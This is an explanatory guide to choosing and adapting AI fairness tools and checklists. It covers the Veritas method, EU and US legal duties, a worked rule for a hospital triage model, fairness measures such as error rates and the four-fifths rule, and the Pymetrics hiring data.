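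Of those 82 tools, 64 are aimed at developers and 44 at designers, a role that in this review includes product managers and compliance experts. Only 15 are aimed at an organisation's leaders, 9 at end-users and 8 at the communities the system affects. A tool can count under more than one role. Coverage also varies by stage, as 49 tools address statistical modelling, but only 14 address the decision about whether the system is worth building, 19 its deployment and 22 its monitoring.

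The gaps are largest at the initial decision to build, when affected communities could have the most influence. The researchers found only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, that involves them at that stage. Most tools for these communities deal with monitoring, by which time the system may already have harmed someone. Only two validated tools, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover every stage.

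Kuehnert and colleagues counted a tool as "validated" if it had been through a hypothetical case study, a test of its code or a pilot in a real organisation, so even the 82 validated tools may not have reduced any harm. They also excluded tools made for a single organisation or for one type of model at one stage. Their counts therefore leave out some of the most closely tailored resources, including any internal company checklists that work well.

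### Guidance for one field

A few open-source projects focus on one field. Mim, Vares and colleagues list fairMLHealth for healthcare, Siren for online news recommendation and a tool for energy management. All three came from companies or individuals, not universities. Kuehnert and colleagues include a medical algorithmic audit, which helps developers look for disparities in the output of a system already in use.

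A resource labelled "healthcare-specific" may offer new measures for the field, or only medical examples of the usual ones. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn also include examples from several fields, such as Fairlearn's hospital dataset. A resource is more clearly specific to a field when it sets out what practitioners should decide and record, as Veritas does for finance.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, set up Veritas with banks, insurers and technology companies. The aim was to help firms apply the regulator's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. The consortium's *FEAT Fairness Principles Assessment Methodology* (2022) has five parts. Suppose a bank applies it to a model that decides who may have a credit card:

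1. The bank writes down the model's business purpose, the people at risk of systematic disadvantage and the harms and benefits they could experience. It then sets fairness objectives. A general toolkit needs a column of groups and a choice of measure, but leaves the user to decide on both.
2. The bank looks for errors and biases in its data and records what it did about them. One likely problem is that it knows who repaid only among the people it accepted in the past. Toolkits generally treat the outcome column as correct.
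3. The bank measures the model against its objectives and estimates the uncertainty. It also examines what other trade-offs between fairness and business aims it could have achieved, and explains why it prefers the one it chose. A toolkit can produce these numbers without anyone having to defend the choice.
4. The bank justifies its use of personal attributes, such as age, and of other data that could stand in for them, such as a postcode. Most toolkits use personal attributes only to compare results between groups, so a user could run the whole audit without asking whether the model should see a customer's age.
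5. The bank plans how it will notice unintended harm after launch and what it will do in response.

Much of this method would also suit a hospital or an employer. It is specific to finance because it is tied to the regulator's principles and comes with worked cases on uses such as credit scoring, marketing and insurance. The cases give a bank's staff a starting list of harms and a familiar example to copy. A team in another field may still do better to start from the method's five parts than from a checklist that names its field but is otherwise generic.

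Under Veritas, the bank chooses its own groups and objectives, so it could still pick a test it can pass. A reviewer can at least challenge the bank's written reasons. The worked cases show that financial firms can complete the assessment, but not that customers receive fairer decisions afterwards.

### Legal duties to test for bias

The law can narrow the choice before a team compares any tools. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include recruitment, credit scoring and school admissions.

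An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. Older guides often give August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, which is now wrong. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, so an employer can face a claim over a biased recruitment tool in the meantime.

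The Act does not name a toolkit or prescribe a fairness measure for these checks, so a provider could use Fairlearn as part of its evidence. A Fairlearn report wouldn't be enough to prove compliance, because the provider would also need to document where the data came from and why it suits the people the system will affect. That documentation is closer to what Veritas covers.

In the United States, legal duties depend on where and how a product is used. New York City has enforced a law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, impose no general duty to audit, but they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims. Employers in California therefore have a reason to test for bias and keep the records.

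### An order of questions for choosing

Teams often start by comparing toolkits' features, but it is quicker to begin with the questions that rule out the most options.

1. **What does the law require for this use, and by when?** If a law fixes the groups, the calculation or the auditor, the team should plan that test first. Other resources can then cover what the legal test misses.
2. **Does a model exist yet?** If not, there is nothing for a toolkit to measure. A checklist or the first part of Veritas is more useful at this point because the team can still change the product's purpose or decide not to build it.
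3. **What does the product output?** Aequitas suits yes-or-no decisions. Fairlearn also handles predicted numbers, LiFT handles ranked lists, and a product that writes text needs a tool designed for language models.
4. **Which data can the team lawfully use?** Most toolkits need a group label for each person and a trustworthy record of outcomes. A team without group labels may still learn something by changing individual cases in the What-If Tool, but it can't calculate error rates by group.
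5. **Who will do the work and act on the result?** A Python package is a poor choice for a compliance officer working alone. If a data scientist runs the test, someone with authority over the product still needs to see the result in a form they understand.
6. **Has someone in the same field already worked through a similar product?** The team should read the examples and check whether they deal with its kind of decision, because a guide to credit scoring may say little about a bank's chatbot.
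7. **Will the software run now and after the next update?** The team should check the date of the latest release, as well as the date of the latest code change, and then try the package on a small dataset whose correct answers it has worked out by hand. If two packages both pass, the one with recent releases is usually the safer choice for a product that the team will keep retraining.

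## Adapting a checklist to a product and a team

A team that has chosen a general checklist still has to fit it to its product. The AI Fairness Checklist from Microsoft Research was written to suit any AI system, and its authors told teams to customise it. Four years later, three of them published a detailed study of how practitioners would do this and the work it involves.

### Designing the checklist with practitioners

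Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) began *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* with the history of checklists in other fields. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the pre-flight checklists that airlines used, and the airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items, and misuse of checklists led to a series of crashes in the 1980s. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Few AI ethics checklists seemed to have had much input from practitioners, apart from one that Spotify made for its own music recommendations.

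The researchers therefore designed their checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The others included designers, software engineers and consultants.

The work started with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist from existing ones and earlier research. In a first round of workshops, 19 practitioners stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, add or remove, and put coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or hard for their team. The researchers revised the draft and took it to a second round with 21 practitioners, who also reacted to storyboards (short sequences of drawings)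 showing good and bad ways a company might use the checklist. The researchers then revised it again.

The interviews showed that fairness work mostly depended on individuals raising problems on their own initiative. One described being "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried about their careers. Participants hoped that an official checklist would let anyone raise a concern without looking like a troublemaker. They also wanted to use it when they already stopped to review their work. Madaio and colleagues call these moments "pause points", a term from medicine, and suggest suitable meetings for each phase.

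Participants worried most about box-ticking. One said that any item with a number to meet would be easy to game. The checklist contains no fairness thresholds, and most of its items are prompts for discussion. The researchers thought structural engineering was a better model than aviation, because structural engineers use checklists to confirm that the right people have discussed the risks, including risks that nobody could have listed in advance.

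### The six phases

The published document, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, follows a product from the first idea to its use by the public.

| Phase | What the team does | Suggested moments |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Describes the system's purpose and the people it may affect; looks for possible harms | Envisioning meetings, product approval meetings |
| Define | Specifies the system's design, its data and its fairness criteria | Specification and design reviews |
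| Prototype | Builds a first version, checks it against the criteria and tries it with users | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews |
| Build | Repeats the checks on the version it plans to release | Go/no-go discussions, reviews before release |
| Launch | Takes part in public benchmarks; sets up ways to receive complaints and shut the system down | Final review before launch |
| Evolve | Monitors the system and its setting, and revises the system | Regular product reviews |

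In the Envision phase, the team considers whether the system should exist, and whom it will give power to and take power from. In the Define phase, the team sets its fairness criteria and decides how to test them, who will judge the results and how far the system may deviate from the criteria. In the Evolve phase, the team revises the system if it no longer meets the criteria. If that is impossible, the team documents why and considers withdrawing the system or shutting it down.

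Many of the items end with a call for a revision or a written explanation and a suggestion to "consider aborting development". They don't specify who makes that decision or what result would require stopping. A team could therefore consider stopping in every phase, carry on every time and still complete the checklist. The preamble calls the items a starting point for teams to customise and warns that completing them will not guarantee fairness.

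### How practitioners would adapt it

For the 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. The participants included machine-learning engineers, data scientists, a product manager, a designer and a policy adviser. Each described a recent project, then worked through the checklist and changed it to suit their product while thinking aloud. They also drew storyboards of how their team would make and use the changes, and commented on other participants' storyboards.

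Most participants had to imagine at least part of this. Of the six who had used a checklist at work, three had used the Microsoft Research checklist, one had used Deon, and two had used checklists for sales and solutions architecture. The other nine were describing what they would do with an AI fairness checklist, and might do something different under a real deadline. The researchers found participants through contacts and message boards about AI fairness, and most worked for large technology companies. The researchers had also helped to write a checklist they asked about, which may have made some participants less critical.

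Deng and colleagues cite this study as a sign that practitioners now customise checklists and build them into their work. The study had only four participants who had used an AI ethics or fairness checklist, so it is weak evidence of a trend and more useful as a description of the work a team should expect.

Madaio and colleagues call much of this "articulation work", a term from workplace research for the planning, coordination, persuasion and finding of resources that make other work possible. A data scientist might calculate error rates for each group in an afternoon. The articulation work could include getting permission to use data on race, persuading a manager to allow the time and agreeing who will act on the result. The researchers found that colleagues and employers tend to undervalue this work, so a project plan may allow no time for it.

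Teams adapting a checklist first had to cut and add items. A data science manager who consulted on health projects added field-specific concerns, such as protecting patient information under HIPAA, a US health privacy law. This manager's team went through its ethics checklist either at a half-day meeting at the start of a project or at a separate meeting. A product manager wanted to know whether a team could skip irrelevant phases. Some participants did not know how to make large changes or doubted that they were free to make them.

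Others wanted to regroup the items. The policy adviser would have broken up the six phases and sorted the items by theme, such as fairness testing or affected groups, because some topics come up at several points in a project. Teams that build on another company's large pretrained model have a different reason to rearrange the list. They start after that company has chosen the training data and built the model, so they have to decide which items they can still do themselves and which only the model's developer could do.

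Participants also wanted to fit the checklist into reviews their organisations already held. The policy adviser suggested adding fairness to the privacy review because colleagues were suffering from "review fatigue". This saves a meeting, but privacy reviewers may treat fairness as a minor part of privacy, and two departments may disagree about who is in charge. Several participants wanted to put the items into the software they used to manage projects and release code. Such software suits tasks that someone can finish and close, whereas a team may need to reopen a fairness question whenever the product changes. Some organisations had proprietary software that made it hard to add a checklist, so their teams would have to invent workarounds.

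A later study, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026), supports the use of existing meetings. It describes guidelines for fitting the Act's duties into the regular reviews of teams that work in sprints, which are cycles that usually last a few weeks. Participants rated heavyweight documentation templates as the least feasible part of the guidelines. Teams would probably resist a long fairness form too, even if every question on it suited the product.

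The next step was to turn broad checklist items into tasks that someone could do. The policy adviser loved the question about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For a hospital model, a nurse might list the decisions staff now make that the model would influence. Someone must then assign the task, set a deadline and decide what counts as a finished answer.

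Finally, teams had to set priorities. The policy adviser wanted to know which items a team must do immediately and which could wait, and many participants were unsure who had the power to decide. Starting with the harms that affect the most users or the highest-paying markets can itself be unfair, because small groups and poorer markets then wait longest.

### What the team learns

Some participants thought the discussion was worth more than the finished list. The data science manager said the team could refer to it in later disagreements. If someone asked why a dataset included race, colleagues could point to the first meeting, where they had agreed that they needed that information to measure differences between groups. A cloud solutions architect expected that people who plan projects would become more aware of possible harms after working through a checklist a few times.

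If this is right, a central office that hands every team a ready-made list would save time but lose some of the benefit, because teams would get suitable questions without having worked out why they mattered. But the only evidence is what participants said. The researchers did not test anyone's awareness before and after, or compare these teams with others that used the checklist unchanged.

The hour-long interviews about customising the checklist did not measure whether any product became fairer. They were also not the pilot studies with teams that Madaio and colleagues planned in 2020 to evaluate the checklist. Such gaps are common. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations examined whether people could use a tool, often in small studies away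 from their normal work. To show that a checklist is effective, researchers would need evidence that using it changed how teams build systems or what those systems do.

### Who approves the result

In nearly all the interviews in the 2024 study, it was unclear who should own the adapted checklist. Participants also didn't know who could declare an item complete or stop a launch after a bad result. Most thought the checklist should be adapted by product, project or program managers, who already handled legal and compliance requirements. The product manager in the study wanted a trained adviser with the authority to say that a project should not go ahead. But the data science manager worried that people might treat the checklist as busywork if a compliance officer made every project complete one.

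More recent evidence suggests that product managers can't fill this gap alone. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. In the survey, 77% said it was a challenge to know what responsible use looks like, and only 30% had tested for fairness or bias. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed other teams had already dealt with the matter. Their employers rewarded them for releasing products. They saw their role as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and few thought it was their job to decide whether a product is acceptable.

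Survey respondents who reported a commitment from their leaders had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of reporting each responsible practice. Both the commitment and the practices were self-reported, so this does not prove that leadership caused the difference, but it does fit with what the interviewees said. Senior people seem to be absent from many fairness decisions. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, only 4 of 26 practitioners said that managers or authorities guided or approved such decisions.

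A product manager can still organise the work, but someone with power over the launch needs to approve it. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* warns of the "false reassurance" of appointing a compliance officer with no authority over the team's day-to-day work.

Few participants in the 2024 study described involving specialists from outside their team, although a data scientist working on health wanted clinicians, nurses and billing staff to take part. Deng and colleagues found that good experts are expensive and have little time. Teams in two of the studies they reviewed wanted experts to help evaluate a model but could not afford them or fit their schedules. In every healthcare study in the review, privacy rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. A team that needs a nurse's judgement should therefore arrange the nurse's time and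 data access before it finalises its checklist.

### Rewriting one item for hospital triage

Suppose a hospital is developing a model for its emergency department, where a triage nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency. The model would use the information available at triage to flag patients who are likely to be critically ill, so that staff see them sooner.

In the Prototype phase of the general checklist, the team assesses the system against its fairness criteria. If the system fails, the team revises it, or documents why it can't and considers stopping. The hospital could rewrite the item like this:

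| Part | General item | Triage version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the prototype meet the fairness criteria? | Does the model miss critically ill patients more often in some groups than in others? |
| Outcome | The team decides | The patient entered intensive care within 24 hours or died during the visit |
| Groups | The team decides | Race, sex, age band and need for an interpreter; also race and sex together |
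| Owner | Nobody named | The department's lead nurse, with a data scientist to run the test |
| Approver | Nobody named | The chief medical officer, after hearing from patient representatives |
| Evidence required | The team decides | Each group's miss rate and number of critically ill patients, from the hospital's own records; the nurses' miss rates on the same visits; a doctor's review of missed cases |
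| Stopping rule | Consider aborting development | No use with patients unless the 95% interval for the gap between any two groups lies wholly below 10 percentage points, and the model misses no larger a share than the nurses do in any group while flagging at most 15% of arrivals |

The numbers in the stopping rule are invented, and a real hospital would have to choose its own with clinicians and patients. The outcome comes from *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, which used it for an emergency triage model.

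If the model is checked against the urgency levels that nurses assigned in the past, it could score well by repeating their mistakes. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US emergency departments and estimated that staff had assigned the wrong level in about a third of them. Triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* found significant racial differences in triage accuracy at one hospital.

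The chosen outcome leaves out patients who die at home after the hospital wrongly sends them there. The doctor's review should therefore include patients who returned soon after a visit.

The comparison with nurses is needed because a model could miss half of the critically ill patients in every group, which would be dangerous even though the miss rates were equal. The limit on flags is needed because a model could avoid missing anyone by flagging everyone, which would leave the nurses no better informed.

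The test combines race and sex because checking each separately can hide a problem, as the false match rates for Black women showed in the police face-matching test. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* notes that many fairness methods consider only one trait at a time. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined race and sex together when they tested language models on triage.

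The stopping rule uses an interval because a model can pass a significance test simply because there is too little data to detect a disparity. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts deterioration in children in intensive care. The model detected 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The study reported the model as fair across groups because the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07). But a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true gap anywhere from about zero to about 50 percentage points.

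Under the triage rule, the hospital has to show that the gap is small. Suppose that the model misses 20% of critically ill patients in each of two groups, and that the test includes *n* such patients from each. The 95% interval for the gap then extends on either side of zero by about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*)

With 100 patients in each group, this is 11 points. The model can't pass even though its miss rates are identical in both groups, because a true gap of more than 10 points is still plausible. With 500 in each group, it is 5 points, and the model passes.

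The hospital may never see 500 critically ill patients from its smaller groups, in which case the rule would block the model indefinitely. That could harm patients if the nurses are missing more critically ill patients than the model would. The team should agree on a fallback before it sees any results, such as pooling records with other hospitals or running a limited trial in which a flag can move a patient up the queue but never down.

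The practitioners who helped design the checklist feared that numerical targets would invite gaming, and this version has several. The team should set these numbers before the test, as it does its choice of measures. It can also choose an approver whose performance won't be judged by whether the product launches on time. It should keep the other items in the phase too. The general checklist recommends testing with a range of users even when a system meets its criteria, since the criteria may not cover every harm. For instance, nurses might trust the model's flags less for patients who speak through an interpreter, which no calculation from old records would reveal.

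For a later item, in the Launch phase, the team decides how it will determine when to withdraw the system. For triage, the lead nurse could repeat the test every quarter and have the authority to switch the model off the same day.

### Reusing an adapted version

A team with a checklist that works will be tempted to copy it for the next product. Something similar happened with Data Cards, structured summaries of where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. *Data Cards* (2022) describes a general template covering 31 themes and reports on the habits of more than 18 people who filled it in.

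People writing dataset cards often copied a finished card for a similar dataset because it was quicker than starting from the blank template. Some of the copied answers were wrong for the new dataset, and errors in one card spread to others. People had also deleted questions that were irrelevant to their own data, so when a later dataset needed those questions, they were missing from the copy and nobody could recover them. Madaio and colleagues describe this as one team's experience, but the original paper reports it as a pattern.

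Each deletion was reasonable for the first dataset, which makes the mistake hard to catch. A reviewer can see a wrong answer on the page but has to know the subject well to notice a missing question. This is the portability trap again, except that the team is reusing a document it has already tailored.

The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose its triage team deleted the checklist's item on consent because it trained the model on old records and had a legal basis for using them without asking each patient. If another team copied that version for a tool that records patients' voices at the front desk, it would have no reminder to ask for their permission.

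The Data Card template offers a partial remedy. Each topic opens with a broad question that applies to almost any dataset, such as whether it contains sensitive information about people, and more detailed questions follow if the answer is yes. A team could treat its checklist similarly by keeping every broad question and recording why any of them does not apply. The checklist should also have separate answers for "not applicable" and "don't know", because some Data Card authors wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Each new product should start from the general version, with earlier adaptations as examples.

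One team found a better way to adapt a template while making a Data Card for a set of photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around people and labelled their apparent age. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. The team traced the problem to the size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image. It added a section on box size to the card and then developed more questions for future image datasets.

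## Choosing the harm, the measure and the level of comparison

A fairness toolkit will compare any groups on any outcome its user supplies. The user has to decide whom the system might harm, what counts as harm, which differences between people could justify unequal outcomes, which measure fits, and at what level to make the comparison. A hiring vendor, for instance, can compare selection rates within each job or across all its clients' jobs, and the two comparisons can give opposite results.

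Some teams skip most of these decisions. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* describes several that inferred fairness from general performance measures such as accuracy. In the earlier screening example, the tool selects members of group B about half as often as members of group A, and a third of those it selects from group B are unqualified. But it classifies 85 of group A's 100 applicants correctly and 88 of group B's, so a team that checked only accuracy would conclude that the tool worked slightly better for group B.

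### Harms, arbitrary traits and good reasons

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, break unfairness into three parts:

- the harm or benefit, meaning what people lose or gain from the system's output, such as a wrong diagnosis or an interview
- morally arbitrary factors, meaning traits that should make no difference to that outcome, such as an applicant's race
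- morally decisive factors, meaning needs, rights or merits that can justify a different outcome, such as how ill a patient is

They connect these parts through a condition called fair equality of chances, which researchers had earlier applied to systems that make predictions. Take a set of people who are alike in every morally decisive respect. The harms and benefits should be spread in the same way among them, whichever arbitrary group they belong to. In symbols, for any two groups *s* and *s′* and every level *d* of the decisive factors,

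F(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F(*b* | *s′*, *d*)

where *b* is the harm or benefit and F is its distribution. Equal averages are not enough. Suppose a chatbot gave men consistently adequate medical answers, and gave women with the same illness a mixture of excellent and dangerous ones. It would fail the condition even if the average quality were identical.

The formula also helps explain why people choose different measures for the same tool. They may disagree about what should earn someone the benefit, such as an interview. If an employer thinks no difference between applicants justifies preferring one to another, the formula requires equal selection rates. If the employer thinks being qualified is a good reason to prefer someone, qualified applicants must have the same chance of an interview in each group, and so must unqualified applicants, which is the criterion of equal error rates.

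*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) makes the related argument that the fairness of unequal outcomes depends on what caused the inequality and on people's moral claims to receive a benefit or avoid a burden. Suppose group B has fewer qualified applicants because local colleges used to exclude its members. Most people would still accept choosing a surgeon by qualifications, but they might not accept choosing people that way for a training scheme meant to teach the missing skills.

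Some factors are hard to classify. Truong and colleagues give the example of a paid subscription, which may seem like a fair reason for better service but tends to exclude poorer users. When a decisive factor overlaps with an arbitrary one, they recommend either weakening the link between them or setting a justified threshold for when the factor may count. They leave the threshold to discussion with experts and affected people.

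They also applied their three parts to published measures of stereotyping in generated text. All three measures they examined assume that nothing could justify a difference between groups. One scores the emotions in a model's stories, for example about a day in the life of a janitor and of an office worker. A gloomier story about the janitor might be a stereotype, or it might reflect low pay and long hours, but the measure treats both the same way.

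A team must also decide how much harm is too much. Truong and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that writes something offensive 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not as mental health support. They recommend ranking possible harms by frequency, severity and distribution across the population, since no team can test for everything.

This framework is conceptual, and Truong and colleagues did not test whether teams that use it choose better measures. They also accept that it cannot resolve moral disagreements. It is useful in practice because a team has to write down what it regards as a good reason, so that someone outside the team can object.

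### How product teams make these choices

Disaggregated evaluation is simple in principle, but *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that its design involves many choices. Some affect the results, and others affect people, including those whose data the team uses.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) took product teams through these choices. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a product or program manager from each team, and seven of the teams then completed two 90-minute workshops in which they planned an evaluation of their own product. Most of the products dealt with language, such as chatbots and text prediction.

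A few teams had a standard measure to start from, such as the word error rate in speech recognition, but most did not. One text-prediction team usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions, but a participant objected that "usage is not a success metric". A group might accept more suggestions because the suggestions are better, or because its members find typing harder. The team had invented new measures of output quality and how serious failures were. Four teams had trouble agreeing whether to use new measures like these or their usual ones.

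In a fraud-detection team, the argument over the measure "came close to becoming a literal fight". Those responsible for detecting fraud wanted a strict model, while the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms wanted a more flexible one that would label fewer of their clients as fraudsters. The team "gave in to the commercial point of view". Nobody had consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag, who would also want fewer false alarms. The companies' position may therefore have helped them, but a company could be satisfied with a low total even if most of the false alarms fell on one group.

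Teams had similar trouble choosing groups. Participants wanted advice from experts and from people with relevant experience, such as speakers of less common dialects, but they usually consulted only customers and users. They therefore suggested relying on their colleagues' experiences. Several also considered using employees' data, because privacy rules made it hard to collect demographic information from anyone else. One participant warned that such data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us".

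Every team identified more groups than it could test, and participants disagreed about where to start. Some wanted to begin with the most severe harms, although they had no way to measure severity. Others preferred to start with problems that were easy to fix. For example, one team could quickly improve its service for speakers of British English, who are unlikely to be among the worst served. Participants also considered which failures might attract bad publicity, an approach that favours groups that can make their complaints spread on social media.

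Many of these difficulties were shared across products, and participants asked their companies for help. One wanted a company-wide list of groups that every team would have to consider, with each team then setting its own priorities. This division of work seems sensible because a central office can research which groups are at risk more thoroughly than a product team can, while the product team knows how a group's members would encounter the product. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* similarly has users identify the groups and harms before they choose a measure.

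The workshops ended at the planning stage, so the study shows where teams get stuck but not whether their evaluations would have found real harms. The researchers encouraged teams to continue the work during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none did. Teams probably need to schedule meetings to make these choices well.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Once a team knows which groups and harms it is concerned about, a decision tree can help it choose a measure. The best-known one comes from the auditing toolkit Aequitas. The team first decides whether it is concerned about who gets selected or about errors. If it is concerned about errors, it then considers what the decision does to people. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples from housing. If a city uses a model to offer housing assistance to people at risk of homelessness, the worst error is to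 miss someone who needs help. False alarms matter more when the city uses a model to choose homes for inspections that can lead to fines.

For each kind of error there are two possible measures, which divide the same number of mistakes by different totals.

| Effect of the decision | What the team wants to know | Measure to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people | Of those who needed help, what share did the system miss? | False negative rate |
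| Helps people | Of those the system passed over, what share needed help? | False omission rate |
| Punishes people | Of those who should have been left alone, what share did it flag? | False positive rate |
| Punishes people | Of those it flagged, what share should have been left alone? | False discovery rate |

The choice of total can change the result. In the screening example, the tool misses 20% of the qualified applicants in each group, so the false negative rates are equal. It rejects 55 people from group A, 10 of them qualified, and 76 from group B, 4 of them qualified, so the false omission rates are 18% and 5%. A team that has decided to focus on missed applicants could report equal rates or a gap of more than three to one, depending on which rate it uses.

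Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* presents a later pilot version of the tree from Carnegie Mellon University for organisations that want measures to match their equity goals. In another later version, the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore chooses between the two totals by asking how heavily the final decision depends on the model. In its hiring example, a person makes the final decision and the main concern is that qualified candidates get the opportunity, so the foundation recommends comparing the share of qualified people selected in each group, which is equivalent to comparing false negative rates. It does not explain why human involvement should favour this total over the other.

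Many decisions belong on both sides of the tree. A fraud alert protects an account holder from a thief but may block a legitimate payment. In such cases, the team should compare both kinds of error.

Equal performance across groups is also an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent a population with real disparities, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. For example, a model could estimate every patient's risk correctly and still make more errors in one group because more of that group's patients are close to the cut-off. Pfohl and colleagues add that if selection bias makes the data unrepresentative, the comparison between groups may be invalid unless the team makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. According to *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's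 Law?*, forcing a model to meet a fairness measure often does not produce the fair distribution that motivated the measure, and it can even cause harm.

In hiring, a team often can't calculate error rates because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The team is left with selection rates, which US employment regulators also look at first.

### The four-fifths rule

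US regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for signs of disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which, as Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains, prohibits employment discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. The calculation starts with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

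A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow US guidance in also requiring the difference to be statistically significant, so that it is unlikely to be due to chance. They calculate

z = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. The difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96.

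Suppose a model recommends 50% of group A and 70% of group B for a job. The impact ratio is 0.71. With 200 applicants from each group, z is 4.1 and the job shows adverse impact. With 20 from each group, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.3, so the difference could easily be chance.

Failing this test does not prove illegal discrimination, and the law is less certain than it was. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order from President Trump put the whole theory of disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and that the effects on employment policy are unclear.

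In Aequitas, the 0.8 figure is an adjustable setting, and at 0.8 every ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. The user also chooses the comparison group, such as the largest group or a historically favoured one. A team that wants to follow the employment rule therefore has to choose the group with the highest selection rate.

### How pooling hides a gap

The rule applies to each job separately. Suppose a vendor has models for two jobs, each with 200 applicants from each group, and the two models favor different groups.

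| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71, against A |
| Job 2 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71, against B |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures look exactly equal, although both jobs fail the test. Members of group A who apply for job 1 benefit from the other model's preference for their group only if they also want job 2.

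Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job's model recommends 80% of applicants and another's recommends 40%, with no difference between groups. If group A sends 100 applications to the first job and 300 to the second, and group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 50% and 70%, and the impact ratio is again 0.71. This gap comes from where people applied. It could still be worth investigating, for instance if the employer's advertisements steer one group towards jobs with lower recommendation rates, but changing the models would not address it.

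### The Pymetrics case

Bommasani and colleagues found the first kind of problem in real job applications that Pymetrics, a US company, screened for other employers. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The researchers treat the rest as rejections, because employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look at people the software did not recommend. Since each model was trained on a different group of employees, disparities could differ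 between jobs.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of the rate for Black applicants to the rate for white applicants is 0.90, which passes easily. But when the researchers tested each position separately, many failed.

| Result | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
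|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of tested positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% (82 of 772) | 5.32% (47 of 883) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% (36,921) | 18.53% (105,118) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

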